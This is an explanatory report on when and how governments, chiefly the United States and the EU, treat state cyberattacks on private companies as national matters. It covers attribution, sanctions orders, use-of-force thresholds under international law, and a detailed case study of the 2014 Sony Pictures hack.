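# When states treat cyberattacks on private companies as attacks on the nation

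## What does it mean to treat a hack of a company as an attack on the nation?

Foreign governments regularly break into the computers of private companies. Most want secrets, some want technology for their own industries, and a few want to do damage. Any such use of computers by a state or its agents, whether to spy, steal, disrupt or destroy, is called a cyber operation. The victim's own government can leave the matter to the company, treat the break-in as a crime and look for someone to charge, or treat it as an offence against the country and answer the foreign state directly.

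A hacked company owns the network, pays for the repairs and often holds much of the evidence, but it has few ways to respond to a state. Companies can help detect and trace intruders, as Siebens and Pytlak (2025) point out in *Beyond Denial*, but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. No government could do that for every intrusion, because Microsoft alone reportedly blocks 600 million attacks a day on its customers. Governments therefore use thresholds, which are conditions an operation must meet before it draws a particular response. Some thresholds are set out in law, while others can only be inferred from what governments have done.

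### Three meanings of the phrase

When officials call the hack of a company an attack on the nation, they may be making a political statement. After the hack of Sony Pictures in late 2014, Jeh Johnson, then US secretary of homeland security, said it was "not just an attack against a company and its employees" but also one on freedom of expression, in a statement that the Washington Examiner reproduced. With such a statement, a government tells the public and the accused state that it now considers itself a party to the dispute, which makes it harder for it to do nothing afterwards. The statement doesn't change anyone's legal position.

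Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a US president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze property and block transactions. President Obama declared one over malicious cyber activity from abroad on 1 April 2015, and President Trump extended it for another year on 24 March 2026. The Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) again describes the activity as an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy and the economy. "Emergency" is too strong a word for something that has now lasted eleven years. Because the declaration covers a whole class of conduct, the president doesn't have to declare a new emergency when someone steals one company's files. Officials only have to determine that the intruder falls under an existing order.

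At its most serious, treating a hack as an attack on the nation means claiming under international law that a foreign state used force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the use of force, and Article 51 allows self-defence against an armed attack, which is a higher bar on most readings. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, reviewed governments' published positions and found that every state that has addressed the question judges a cyber operation by its consequences. Deaths and extensive physical damage count. Only a handful of states have addressed purely economic harm, although hacked companies mostly lose money and data. *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), a Congressional Research Service brief for the US Congress, reports that there are no internationally accepted criteria for deciding when a state's cyberattack amounts to force.

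A government can assert one of these things and deny another about the same hack. Three days of argument over Sony produced a good example: Senator John McCain called the hack an act of war, and Obama, whose own homeland security secretary had spoken of an attack on the American way of life, called it "cyber vandalism" and promised a proportionate response, according to The Fiscal Times' *Obama Downplays Sony Hacking* (2014). ("Act of war" is not the Charter's term, but the refusal kept Obama well clear of any talk of self-defence.)

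The victim may not want the more serious labels either. Even if a company wants its government's help, calling the attack "war" could give its insurer a reason not to pay. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) describes how insurers refused to pay companies that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars to NotPetya, destructive software that the United States and its allies blamed on the Russian military. The insurers cited policy clauses that exclude acts of war, and the companies sued.

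### What the intruders do

A government's reaction depends a good deal on what the foreign state wanted. The examples below all come from the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on US targets.

- Espionage for security or policy: Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon stole customers' communications from telecommunications companies.
- Commercial espionage, which is spying to give the state's own companies a business advantage: Chinese military hackers took sensitive information from US manufacturers to benefit Chinese state enterprises.
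- Destruction: Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which struck hospitals, shipping companies and drug makers.
- Coercion: North Korean hackers wrecked computers at Sony Pictures over the release of a film.
- Placing access for later use: Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon got into critical infrastructure so that they could disrupt it if ordered to.

Governments tolerate spying for national security more than other kinds of hacking. They accept it "implicitly, if begrudgingly", in a phrase quoted in interface's *Cyber Red Flags*. Siebens and Pytlak argue that states avoid punishing espionage harshly because they do not want to suffer the same penalties for their own. The United States has tried to distinguish commercial espionage from this accepted spying, with a declared policy of not spying on foreign companies to benefit American ones, but not every government makes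 the same distinction.

Eichensehr notes that the border between spying and damaging intrusions blurs in practice. An intruder who can read a company's files can often delete them too, and the Sony hackers stole, destroyed and threatened in a single operation. Volt Typhoon is even harder to classify because access of that kind may do no damage for years. interface ranks the campaign as more aggressive than political espionage but less aggressive than armed conflict, which is roughly where most of the difficult cases fall. A government that discovers such access has to judge what the intruder intends before the harm it fears has happened.

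### The responses available

The mildest response is a private warning. An official tells the foreign government what investigators have found and asks it to stop. Because the warning is private, neither government is publicly embarrassed, and outsiders seldom learn of it.

The next step is public attribution, in which a government publishes its conclusion about who carried out an operation instead of keeping it secret. Publishing embarrasses the accused state, though states that hack routinely are not easily embarrassed. Eichensehr identifies more practical purposes, including improving network defences and laying the groundwork for stronger measures. For example, the United States described Volt Typhoon in a technical advisory of the kind that a company's security staff can use to search their own systems.

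Criminal charges go further because they accuse named people of specific acts and put some of the evidence on the record. Foreign intelligence officers very rarely stand trial, since their own governments will not hand them over. They mostly lose freedom of movement, because they risk arrest if they travel to a country with an extradition treaty. Law enforcement can also act against the networks that hackers use. In September 2024, the FBI announced that it had disrupted a network of hijacked cameras and storage devices that another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, was using to prepare further attacks.

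Cyber sanctions freeze the assets of people or organisations, forbid others to do business with them and may bar them from travel. They hurt a technology contractor that needs foreign customers and banks more than an intelligence officer with a state salary and no foreign account. Expelling diplomats targets the foreign state itself, usually the intelligence officers who work from its embassy, and that state normally expels a similar number in return.

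A state can go further with covert or military cyber operations. Eichensehr cites press reports that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, cut off internet access at a Russian "troll factory" on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, and that in 2019 the United States attacked Iranian missile-launch systems and an intelligence unit involved in mining tankers. These operations show that the United States will use this option, but neither was a response to the hacking of a company, so they provide little evidence of whether it would do so on a company's behalf.

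Force is the last resort, and the law reserves it for self-defence. Schmitt and Pakkam treat it as settled that the force must be necessary and proportionate, that allies may join in, and that a state that suffers an armed attack by computer may reply with conventional weapons. But Siebens and Pytlak write that the vast majority of malicious cyber activity falls far short of an armed attack.

Governments do not have to take these steps in order. They can combine charges with sanctions, or go straight from silence to expulsions. Nearly all the options require the government to first be confident about whom it is accusing.

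### Attribution, in private and in public

Investigators first examine the techniques and malicious software used in the break-in and what the software did. They then trace the infrastructure behind it, such as the servers that sent the software its commands. They also consider evidence about motive and outside reports, including those from security companies, and test rival explanations. US agencies assign a level of confidence to their conclusion. According to the Congressional Research Service, high confidence means investigators see no reasonable doubt and no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible, and low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

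Eichensehr writes that finding the machine used in a cyberattack has become much easier. Identifying the person who used it and linking that person to a government that ordered the attack remain complicated.

Publicly proving who carried out an attack is a separate task, because the best evidence may be secret. In the Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the FBI gave three grounds for blaming North Korea: the software resembled earlier North Korean software, it communicated with internet addresses tied to North Korea, and the tools looked like those used in an attack on South Korean banks and media the year before. The FBI said it could not share everything because it had to protect "sensitive sources and methods". Each of the three grounds depends on an earlier attribution, and the statement includes nothing that would settle doubts about whether North Korea wrote the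 older software. Governments have good reason for this secrecy, since a state that learns how it was watched will block that method. But outsiders cannot tell whether a government is protecting a source or has weak evidence.

International law has no clear rule on how much evidence an accuser must show. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have maintained that public attribution is a political decision, and Eichensehr criticises them for blocking legal standards. She accepts that a government may stay silent even when it knows the culprit, but she would require any government that makes a public accusation to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check it. Domestic law fills part of the gap, since American prosecutors must have probable cause before they can charge anyone. This is one reason an indictment carries more weight than a press statement.

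The Congressional Research Service ranks public claims similarly. A court's finding of guilt comes first, then an indictment, then an official's statement. Claims by security companies rank below these, partly because the companies usually lack access to classified intelligence. They generally name a group they are tracking rather than a state. Claims by the victim rank last, as "conjecture".

### Why a company may not strike back

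US law does not let a company that has traced its attacker break into the attacker's network, delete the stolen files or disable the machines. A business may monitor its own network and block hostile traffic, but "hacking back" means acting on someone else's network, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication. The main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Employees who try to hack back could go to federal prison.

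The bar on companies striking back has practical as well as legal grounds. Attackers often work through other people's machines, so a company that struck back at Flax Typhoon might have disabled a stranger's security camera. A company that misread the evidence might attack the wrong country. The company's government would then have to deal with the consequences of a decision it had not made.

The rule has recently loosened, though not for hacks by states. In March 2026 the Trump administration promised in its cyber strategy to "unleash the private sector", but an official soon explained that this "does not mean hack back", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Yet Another Blog About Cyber Operations*. Five months later, a presidential memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), allowed vetted companies to spy on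 and disrupt foreign criminal groups. They must work under contract to the Justice or Homeland Security department and get written federal approval for each operation. The two officials who run the programme may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force. A hacked company still cannot act on its own, but it can pass what it knows to one of these contractors, which can then propose an operation.

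The memorandum excludes groups that form part of a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction. But officials are to assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Criminal groups with some state support can therefore be targets, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* observes. China's use of freelance hackers suggests that the independence of some groups will be hard to judge. These decisions are mostly hypothetical for now. In mid-October 2026 the administration was still laying the groundwork, and *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that payment and protections for the companies remained unresolved.

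### The main cases

The table lists the charges or public statements in which the United States named the state behind each operation. In several cases there were also sanctions or other measures. The bodies involved are China's army (PLA) and civilian intelligence ministry (MSS), and Russia's military intelligence (GRU) and foreign intelligence (SVR) services.

| Date | Victim | Accused state | Charge or statement |
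|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | US manufacturers and a labour organisation | China (PLA) | Charges against five officers |
| December 2014 | Sony Pictures | North Korea | FBI attribution; charges against three military hackers in February 2021 |
| February 2018 | Companies hit by NotPetya | Russia (GRU) | White House attribution; charges against six officers in October 2020 |
| January 2021 | SolarWinds and its customers | Russia (SVR) | Joint statement by four US agencies |
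| July 2021 | Users of Microsoft Exchange email servers | China (MSS) | Joint attribution with allies |
| February 2024 | Critical infrastructure operators (Volt Typhoon) | China | Public cybersecurity advisory |
| November 2024 | Telecommunications companies (Salt Typhoon) | China | Joint statement by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency |

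## What thresholds does the law set?

American prosecutors could have brought every charge in that table, and officials could have made every statement, without deciding whether a foreign state had broken international law. A government has to meet a threshold in international law before it does something to another state that would normally be unlawful, and a threshold in sanctions law before it freezes the property of someone whom no court has convicted. The thresholds in sanctions law are much lower.

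An invented case makes the tests easier to compare. Hackers in a foreign army break into the computer network of a privately owned factory in Ohio that makes electric motors. They wipe the computers that run the production line, so the factory stands idle for a week and its owner loses $40 million. The hackers injure nobody, break no machinery and take no files. US investigators have high confidence about who did it.

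### Sovereignty and intervention

The lowest threshold in international law is a breach of sovereignty, meaning a state's authority over its own territory. The factory's computers are on American territory, so its private ownership makes no difference, as Schmitt argued in *International Law and Cyber Attacks* (2014). The law is less clear about what hackers must do to those computers to breach sovereignty. Schmitt led the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations. They agreed that physical damage breaches sovereignty but could not agree about harm to data. Schmitt himself thought that planting malicious software in another state's systems, or manipulating those systems, should be enough. If so, the hackers breached American sovereignty when they wiped the computers, and probably earlier.

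Britain holds that sovereignty is a general principle and does not by itself prohibit particular cyber operations, as Jeremy Wright, then its attorney general, argued in 2018. The Netherlands and Romania treat a violation of sovereignty as a wrong in its own right, according to the national positions in *Use of force*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn. On the British view, the United States may have suffered no international wrong in the factory case, and without one it could not lawfully take countermeasures.

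A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a wronged state may use to make the wrongdoer stop. The United States could, for instance, break into the foreign army's servers and disable them. Schmitt stresses that only states have this right, and that it is subject to strict limits on notice, proportionality and timing. A government that hires a company to act on its behalf is responsible for what the company does. Timing is a problem in this case because the attack ended after a week, but Schmitt says a victim may still act if the operation appears to be the first in a longer campaign, or in some circumstances to obtain reparation.

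The foreign state must also be legally responsible for the hackers. A state is always responsible for its own soldiers, even when they exceed their orders, but it is responsible for an outside group only if it directed and controlled the group or later adopted the operation as its own. Where neither is true, Schmitt turns to a duty of "due diligence," which not every government accepts as binding. Under this duty, a state that fails to stop harmful operations from its territory commits a wrong of its own, and the victim state may take countermeasures in response. A victim state that cannot identify the culprit may plead necessity, but only against a grave and imminent peril to an essential national interest, and a week without one factory's motors falls far short of that.

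Prohibited intervention is coercion by one state in matters that another is entitled to decide for itself. Funding rebels is the classic example, and the Tallinn experts added the manipulation of election returns. Schmitt thinks that disrupting a private company falls outside the rule. That would change if hackers stopped production at a motor factory and said it could resume once Washington dropped a tariff, because they would then be using the factory to force a decision on the government. Suella Braverman, then British attorney general, read the rule more widely in 2022 and argued that it could cover disruption of the systems that support lending and saving across an economy, though disrupting one motor factory would not meet that description either.

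A state can respond to unlawful intervention with countermeasures. A government that accepts the sovereignty rule can already take them for a violation of sovereignty, so it gains little by also proving coercion. Britain does not accept that rule, so it treats intervention as the lowest threshold.

### Force and armed attack

States including Germany and the Netherlands decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its "scale and effects" with those of conventional weapons. The International Court of Justice used that phrase in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, to distinguish armed attacks from lesser violence. In 2012 the United States gave three examples of cyber operations that would qualify as a use of force: causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash.

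The comparison is harder to make for the factory, where hackers wiped the computers and closed the plant for a week without physically damaging it. A bomb that closed the plant for a week would plainly be a use of force, but the closure would result from physical damage. Italy calls it "controversial" whether loss of function alone can count as a use of force, though it sees a case for including operations that interrupt essential services.

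For cases like this, the Tallinn Manual offers eight factors, which come from Schmitt's earlier academic work.

| Factor | What a government considers | The idle factory |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Injury, damage and harm to national interests | No injury or physical damage; one company's losses |
| Immediacy | How soon the effects appear | Within hours |
| Directness | How closely the harm follows from the operation | Wiping the computers stopped the line |
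| Invasiveness | How far the intruders got into protected systems | Deep, but into a commercial network |
| Measurability | Whether the harm can be quantified | Seven days and $40 million |
| Military character | Links to armed forces or military operations | Army hackers, civilian target |
| State involvement | How closely the state took part | Its own soldiers did it |
| Presumptive legality | Whether international law generally permits such conduct, as it does propaganda | No such presumption for sabotage |

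Most of the right-hand column suggests a use of force, but the factors can't simply be counted, because severity outweighs the rest. In the Congressional Research Service's summary, physical harm to people or property is enough by itself to qualify as a use of force, while minor inconvenience or irritation never is. The Dutch government endorses the factors only as indications, and the Danish government notes that few states have publicly endorsed them. Few governments seem likely to call the factory case a use of force.

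Some governments have left open the possibility that a large enough financial loss could make a cyber operation a use of force. The Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, and two Dutch advisory bodies concluded in 2011 that purely economic pressure does not count. But the Dutch government said in 2019 that it could not rule out treating an operation with a "very serious financial or economic impact" as force. *Denmark's Position Paper* (2023) gives the example of an operation that cripples a state's financial system and causes significant economic damage. According to the CCDCOE, France and Norway also accept that an operation without physical effects might qualify. France would consider factors such as who was behind the operation, how far they got and what they were aiming at.

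Britain's test is whether a cyberattack has the same or similar effects as physical weapons, while the United States emphasises death, injury and significant destruction.

The wider view, that economic harm might count as a use of force, is still mostly theoretical. Its supporters do not say how much harm would be enough, and their examples concern whole economies. As of 2022, according to the CCDCOE, no victim of a non-destructive operation against national infrastructure had called it a use of force. States that rely on trade restrictions and asset freezes also have a reason to be careful, since these measures can do enormous economic damage and those states do not want them to be called force.

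If the hackers had disabled a furnace's safety controls and caused an explosion that killed dozens of workers, the United States would have had a strong claim that it had suffered an armed attack and had a right of self-defence. Some of the Tallinn experts would also count as an armed attack an operation that caused a state's economic collapse without physical damage, but the Congressional Research Service holds that economic hardship does not qualify.

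Most states accept a gap between the threshold for a use of force and the higher one for an armed attack. A victim of force that falls short of an armed attack may take countermeasures but may not reply with force. The United States rejects the gap and holds that any illegal use of force permits self-defence, which CCDCOE's *Self defence* calls an "outlier position". Schmitt suspects that the American view makes other governments more reluctant to describe a cyber operation as force, because the United States might treat that description as grounds for a forceful response.

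NATO's threshold is also armed attack. Article 5 of its treaty treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all. At their 2014 summit in Wales, the allies declared that a cyberattack could trigger the article and that the North Atlantic Council, which acts by consensus, would decide case by case. In Brussels in 2021, they added that the cumulative impact of significant malicious cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. They have not published how many deaths or how much damage would be enough, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that NATO does not define cyberattacks as clear military action.

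Even after Article 5 is invoked, each ally chooses the action it thinks necessary, which need not be military. Article 4 provides for consultation when an ally's security is threatened, and the United States could request it over the Ohio factory. It would have no realistic claim under Article 5 for one idle plant, but a claim based on fifty idle plants in a month would be harder to dismiss.

### The American sanctions order

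Executive Order 13694, in which President Obama declared the cyber emergency after the Sony hack, also sets the test for sanctions. The treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state, must find that the activity came from abroad or that someone abroad directed it. The activity must have contributed materially to a threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to result in one. And it must have had the purpose of causing, or have involved, at least one listed harm. The current list comes from section 9 of a January 2025 order, which Congress printed as the White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025):

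- Harming computers that support an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector, or compromising the services that such an organisation provides.
- Disrupting any computer or network, or compromising the integrity of the information stored on it.
- Misappropriating money, intellectual property, confidential business information or personal data for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain.
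- Tampering with or stealing information in order to interfere with elections, or in a way that does so.
- Carrying out a ransomware attack on Americans, the US government or US allies and partners.

Many descriptions of the order are out of date because it has been amended. In the White House (2015) text, the threat had to be "significant", as did most of the harms, such as disruption or misappropriation. The theft clause covered trade secrets but not intellectual property in general. President Obama added the election clause in December 2016, in the White House's *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* (2017), citing the growing use of cyber operations to undermine democratic processes. President Biden's January 2025 amendment removed "significant" from the main threat test and from the harms, widened the theft clause and added ransomware.

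Biden also added a separate ground for sanctions: gaining or trying to gain unauthorised access to the computers of Americans, allies or partners. It requires no disruption or commercial motive, but here the threat must still be "significant". The theft clause requires commercial advantage or private gain, so it does not cover ordinary espionage, such as a foreign intelligence service copying a company's files for its own government's use. Officials can now sanction the people involved for the break-in if they find that it created a significant threat.

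President Trump kept these changes when he amended the order in June 2025. The White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) replaced "any person" with "any foreign person" in the two main clauses, so they no longer apply to Americans, and left the rest of the test unchanged. The 2025 amendment was still the latest one cited when the Treasury used the order in November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *November 5, 2026* (2026), a private digest of Treasury notices.

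Its target that day was Chui Kok Wa, a Malaysian whom the Treasury accused of leading a scam network in Madagascar. The network's alleged thefts from Americans included digital assets worth over $400,000. That is a serious crime, but it is hard to see how it threatens the security or economy of the United States, unless officials are counting the scam industry as a whole. Obama had promised to go after "the worst of the worst", as Friedman recalls in *The U.S. Playbook for Digital Warfare*, but the threat test now seems to exclude very little.

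The attack on the motor factory easily meets the threshold because the hackers disrupted computers, which is a listed harm whether or not the victim belongs to a critical infrastructure sector. Friedman traces that clause partly to Iranian attacks that flooded American banks' websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013. Under the 2015 wording, Treasury lawyers would have had to argue that a lost week of production at one plant was a significant disruption and posed a significant threat to the country. They no longer have to show that either the disruption or the threat was significant.

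Under the order, the Treasury can sanction those who benefit from a theft as well as the thieves. Suppose the army had copied the factory's motor designs and passed them to a manufacturer at home. The Treasury could sanction that manufacturer for receiving or using the designs if the manufacturer knew they had been stolen by computer and the theft posed the required threat. No company need have gained a commercial advantage from the designs, since receipt by a "commercial entity" outside the United States is enough. Friedman says US sanctions programmes rarely target both supply and demand in this way. The manufacturer's knowledge would be hard to prove, because a ministry can hand over drawings without explaining where they came from.

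Other clauses cover anyone who gives material support to these activities, companies owned or controlled by blocked people, and failed attempts. The 2025 text added leaders, senior executives and board members of the organisations involved. A sanctioned manufacturer's directors could therefore lose access to their own American assets, even if they never handled the stolen designs.

### Congress's Russia law and the European test

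Executive Order 13694 leaves the decision to impose sanctions to the executive. In 2017 Congress tried to limit that discretion, at least for Russia. Section 224 of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) provides that the president "shall" sanction anyone who knowingly engages in "significant activities undermining cybersecurity" on behalf of the Russian government. The bill passed the House by 419 votes to 3 and the Senate by 98 to 2. Friedman attributes the bill to doubts about whether Trump would hold Russia accountable.

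The statutory definition, in the U.S. Code's *Imposition of sanctions with respect to activities of the Russian Federation*, includes significant efforts to disrupt or destroy a network and significant attacks with destructive software. It also includes significant efforts to steal or release information, but only if the purpose is to conduct influence operations or to cause a significant misappropriation for commercial advantage or private gain. The definition does not list ordinary espionage but could still cover it, because the word "includes" suggests the list is not exhaustive.

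Section 224 is stricter than the current executive order in one way, because the activity must still be significant. It is easier to meet in another, because the victim can be "any person" and officials do not have to find any threat to the country. If the army that idled the Ohio factory were Russian, the president would only have to decide whether the attack was significant, but section 224 would not apply if the army were Chinese.

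The word "shall" also creates only a conditional duty. It applies once the president determines that someone meets the definition, and section 224 sets no deadline for that determination. Not making the determination is much simpler than waiving the initial sanctions afterward, which requires the president to certify that Russia has made significant efforts to reduce its intrusions and to find in writing that the waiver serves vital national security interests or helps to enforce the law.

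The European Union's test is more explicit about economic harm. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019) covers cyberattacks from outside the EU that have a "significant effect" and threaten the Union or its members. Attempts count if the potential effect was significant. The regulation names seven factors, any of which may be relevant:

- the scope, scale, impact or severity of the disruption
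- the number of people or organisations affected
- the number of member states concerned
- the economic loss, including loss from large-scale theft of intellectual property
- the economic benefit to the perpetrator or others
- the amount or nature of the data stolen
- the nature of any commercially sensitive data the intruders accessed

If the factory were in Bavaria, the week's disruption and the roughly €40 million in losses would support sanctions, but the fact that the attack hit only one company in one member state would weigh against them. The regulation sets no minimum for any factor, so the Council could decide either way. If the hackers had stolen the motor designs, several more factors would apply and the case for sanctions would be stronger, even though the theft would be no closer to a use of force. The EU can also act over attacks on non-member countries when its foreign policy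 objectives require it, so the Council could in principle sanction the hackers who idled the plant in Ohio.

In practice the main hurdle is political, because the member states must agree unanimously on each listing. Agreement is easier than it might be because the EU can list people and organisations without having to accuse their government. The EU made its first listings in July 2020, more than a year after adopting the regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* shows further listings in March 2026, including companies based in Iran and China, and in July 2026, when the Council listed nine people from Russia and four organisations over cyberattacks and other hostile activity. The legal framework now runs until May 2028.

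### What the critical infrastructure label does

A 2001 US statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The sanctions order uses a cruder definition, based on the sixteen sectors named in Presidential Policy Directive 21 of 2013, which include energy, communications, financial services and critical manufacturing. (A 2024 memorandum replaced the directive but kept the same sixteen.) Critical manufacturing includes electrical equipment, so the Ohio factory probably belongs to a critical infrastructure sector because of what it makes, even though the country would barely notice its loss.

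The EU regulation instead covers infrastructure that is essential for the vital functions of society or for people's health, safety, security and well-being. It expressly includes undersea cables and objects in space. A motor factory would probably not meet that description, but an attack on one could still be covered, because the regulation separately protects essential services, state functions and classified information, and its list of targets is only illustrative.

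Labeling a target critical infrastructure has limited effect in international law. Estonia treats an operation against critical infrastructure as a use of force when it results in serious damage, injury or death, so the classification still depends on the consequences. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on several voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. One says that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its operation through cyber activity that violates their international obligations. This norm adds little where the law is already in dispute, because a state that denies breaking any obligation can also deny breaching the norm. It is also poorly suited to dormant access like Volt Typhoon's.

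The same experts agreed that states should protect their critical infrastructure and respond to appropriate requests for help from other states whose infrastructure is under attack. Neither norm obliges a government to name the attacker or retaliate. American policy assigns each sector a federal agency to share information with companies and help them prepare, while companies are responsible for much of the reporting. A 2022 law directs the US cybersecurity agency to require certain operators to report major incidents within 72 hours.

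Sanctions are optional no matter how critical the victim is. Executive Order 13694 expressly creates no right enforceable against the government, so the factory's owner could not sue to make the Treasury impose sanctions.

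## Why did the United States answer the Sony Pictures hack?

Hackers wiped Sony Pictures' computers in November 2014. No law obliged the US government to do anything for the studio, and President Obama had not yet signed the general cyber sanctions order. Less than six weeks later, the FBI had blamed North Korea, Obama had promised to respond, and the Treasury had imposed sanctions on North Korean officials. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division and took part in the response, noted in *Assistant Attorney General John P. Carlin Delivers Remarks* (2015) that the United States had never before publicly named the state behind a destructive attack on an American company.

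### The film and the attack

*The Interview* is a comedy in which the CIA recruits a talk-show host and his producer to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. Sony released the first trailer on 11 June 2014. Sixteen days later, North Korea's ambassador sent the UN secretary-general a letter calling distribution of the film "the most undisguised terrorism and an act of war", according to *Sony's Nightmare Before Christmas*, a case study of the hack (DeSimone and Horton, 2017). The head of Sony's Japanese parent company was also uneasy and asked for changes, including a milder death scene for Kim. The edits pushed the release from October to Christmas Day.

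The hackers were probably inside Sony's network by late September. The most detailed account of how they got in is Shields's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), an FBI agent's affidavit supporting charges against a North Korean programmer named Park Jin Hyok. The hackers first used fake Facebook accounts to post links on the pages of the film and its actors. The links were presented as nude photographs of celebrities but led to malware. The FBI found no sign that anyone at Sony had clicked on them. On 25 September, a Sony employee received an email that appeared to come from an executive at a real business, with a link to what looked like a video advertisement. Shields thinks the employee opened the file, because the next day a Sony computer began contacting a Chinese internet address that the hackers had written into it.

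They then had two months to explore Sony's network. The program they released on 24 November contained the names of about 10,000 Sony computers. It overwrote the records that a computer needs to start up and find its files, and it displayed a threat from the "Guardians of Peace" with the sound of gunshots and a scream. Thousands of machines stopped working. Sony took its whole network offline, and its staff went back to old BlackBerry phones and paper cheques.

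Over the following weeks the hackers published about 200 gigabytes of stolen data, including unreleased films, employees' medical records and Social Security numbers, and executives' gossipy emails. Their aim was unclear at first. Three days before the wiping, they had emailed Sony executives to ask for money, without mentioning the film. They first publicly told Sony to stop showing "the movie of terrorism" on 8 December, after several security companies had pointed to North Korea.

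On 16 December the hackers warned people to stay away from cinemas showing *The Interview* and to remember 11 September 2001. An official at the Department of Homeland Security told Fortune (2014) that there was no credible intelligence of an active plot against cinemas. Sony cancelled the Christmas release the next day anyway. It reversed that decision within a week and released the film on 24 December, online and through the few cinema chains willing to show it.

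### The government's response

The day after the cancellation, White House press secretary Josh Earnest called the hack a "serious national security matter" and said officials were working on a "proportional response" (Miller, 2014). Obama's homeland security adviser and his cyber coordinator were attending daily meetings about it, according to Next TV's *White House Contemplating Proportional Response to Sony Hack*. Carlin later wrote in a memoir that his first task at one Situation Room briefing was to explain the plot of a "vulgar screwball comedy" to the president, as Livelli (2019) recounts in *Book Review*.

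On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea for the hack. Obama told reporters the same day that Sony had made a mistake by pulling the film, and that the United States would respond "in a place and time and manner that we choose", according to CRN's *President Obama Criticizes Sony Pictures, Says U.S. To Respond To Attack* (2014). He had no obvious way to respond in kind because, as DeSimone and Horton point out, North Korea has no private companies for the United States to attack, even if it were willing to. They think the response may have included a covert cyber operation, but the measure the government announced was financial.

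Obama signed Executive Order 13687 on 2 January 2015. According to the legal news site Mondaq, it blocked the assets of anyone the Treasury determined to be an official of the North Korean government or the ruling Workers' Party, and of any organisation that the government or party controlled. The Treasury immediately used the order against ten people and three organisations, which its Office of Foreign Assets Control listed in *Imposition of Sanctions Pursuant to Executive Order 13687 on January 2, 2015* (2015).

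These people qualified for sanctions because of their positions, so officials did not have to show that any of them had taken part in the hack. Nothing made public ties any of the ten to the attack. Two of the three organisations were arms traders. The third was the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence agency that Friedman identifies as the hackers' parent body, so the sanctions probably reached the culprit.

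In the White House's *Letter -- Imposing Additional Sanctions with Respect to North Korea* (2015), Obama told Congress that he was expanding an emergency that dated from 2008. The order's finding, reproduced by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), listed the cyberattack on Sony among North Korea's "provocative, destabilizing, and repressive actions and policies". Obama therefore didn't have to claim that the loss of one studio's computers was a national emergency by itself. Friedman argues that the hack arguably fell short of the "unusual and extraordinary threat" that the law on emergency powers requires, and that the administration stretched its authority to cover it, but this overstates how much that authority depended on the hack.

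The sanctions had little visible effect. Friedman writes that North Korea appeared largely unmoved, which is unsurprising given how isolated the country already was. Its hackers went on to steal from banks.

### Was it really North Korea?

Several security experts doubted the FBI's conclusion that North Korea was responsible. Jaime Blasco of the security company AlienVault said that "you can fake everything" online, and the researcher Bruce Schneier found it "just weird" that a government would retaliate over a film. The early demand for money also did not fit the official account well. DeSimone and Horton note that some doubters accepted that the technical analysis pointed to North Korea, and objected in general terms rather than disputing specific evidence.

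The private companies that blamed North Korea made much the same comparison as the FBI. The Sony hackers' methods resembled those used in March 2013 to wipe about 30,000 computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. The companies' and the FBI's findings therefore both depended on the earlier attribution of that attack to North Korea.

US officials had better evidence than they made public. Kaplan, a journalist who wrote a history of cyber war, reports that the National Security Agency's hackers were certain North Korea was responsible. DeSimone and Horton cite a *New York Times* article in which officials said the agency had broken into North Korean networks before the Sony attack. If so, that helps explain the government's confidence, but nobody outside the government could have checked this in December 2014.

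The criminal complaint against Park gave outsiders much more evidence to examine. Shields signed it on 8 June 2018, and prosecutors unsealed it in September 2018. By then investigators had obtained about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. They found that someone using a North Korean internet address had scanned a Sony web server on 22 September 2014, two months before the hackers wiped Sony's computers. They also found connections from North Korean addresses to accounts that the hackers used to research Sony's staff and send malicious software.

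The investigators traced one of the fake Facebook users, "Andoson David", to an email account with many connections to accounts that Park used at Chosun Expo. Shields describes the company as a front for the North Korean government. According to MyNewsLA, federal prosecutor Tracy Wilkison also alleged that North Korean officials had done government business through an email account that the hackers used.

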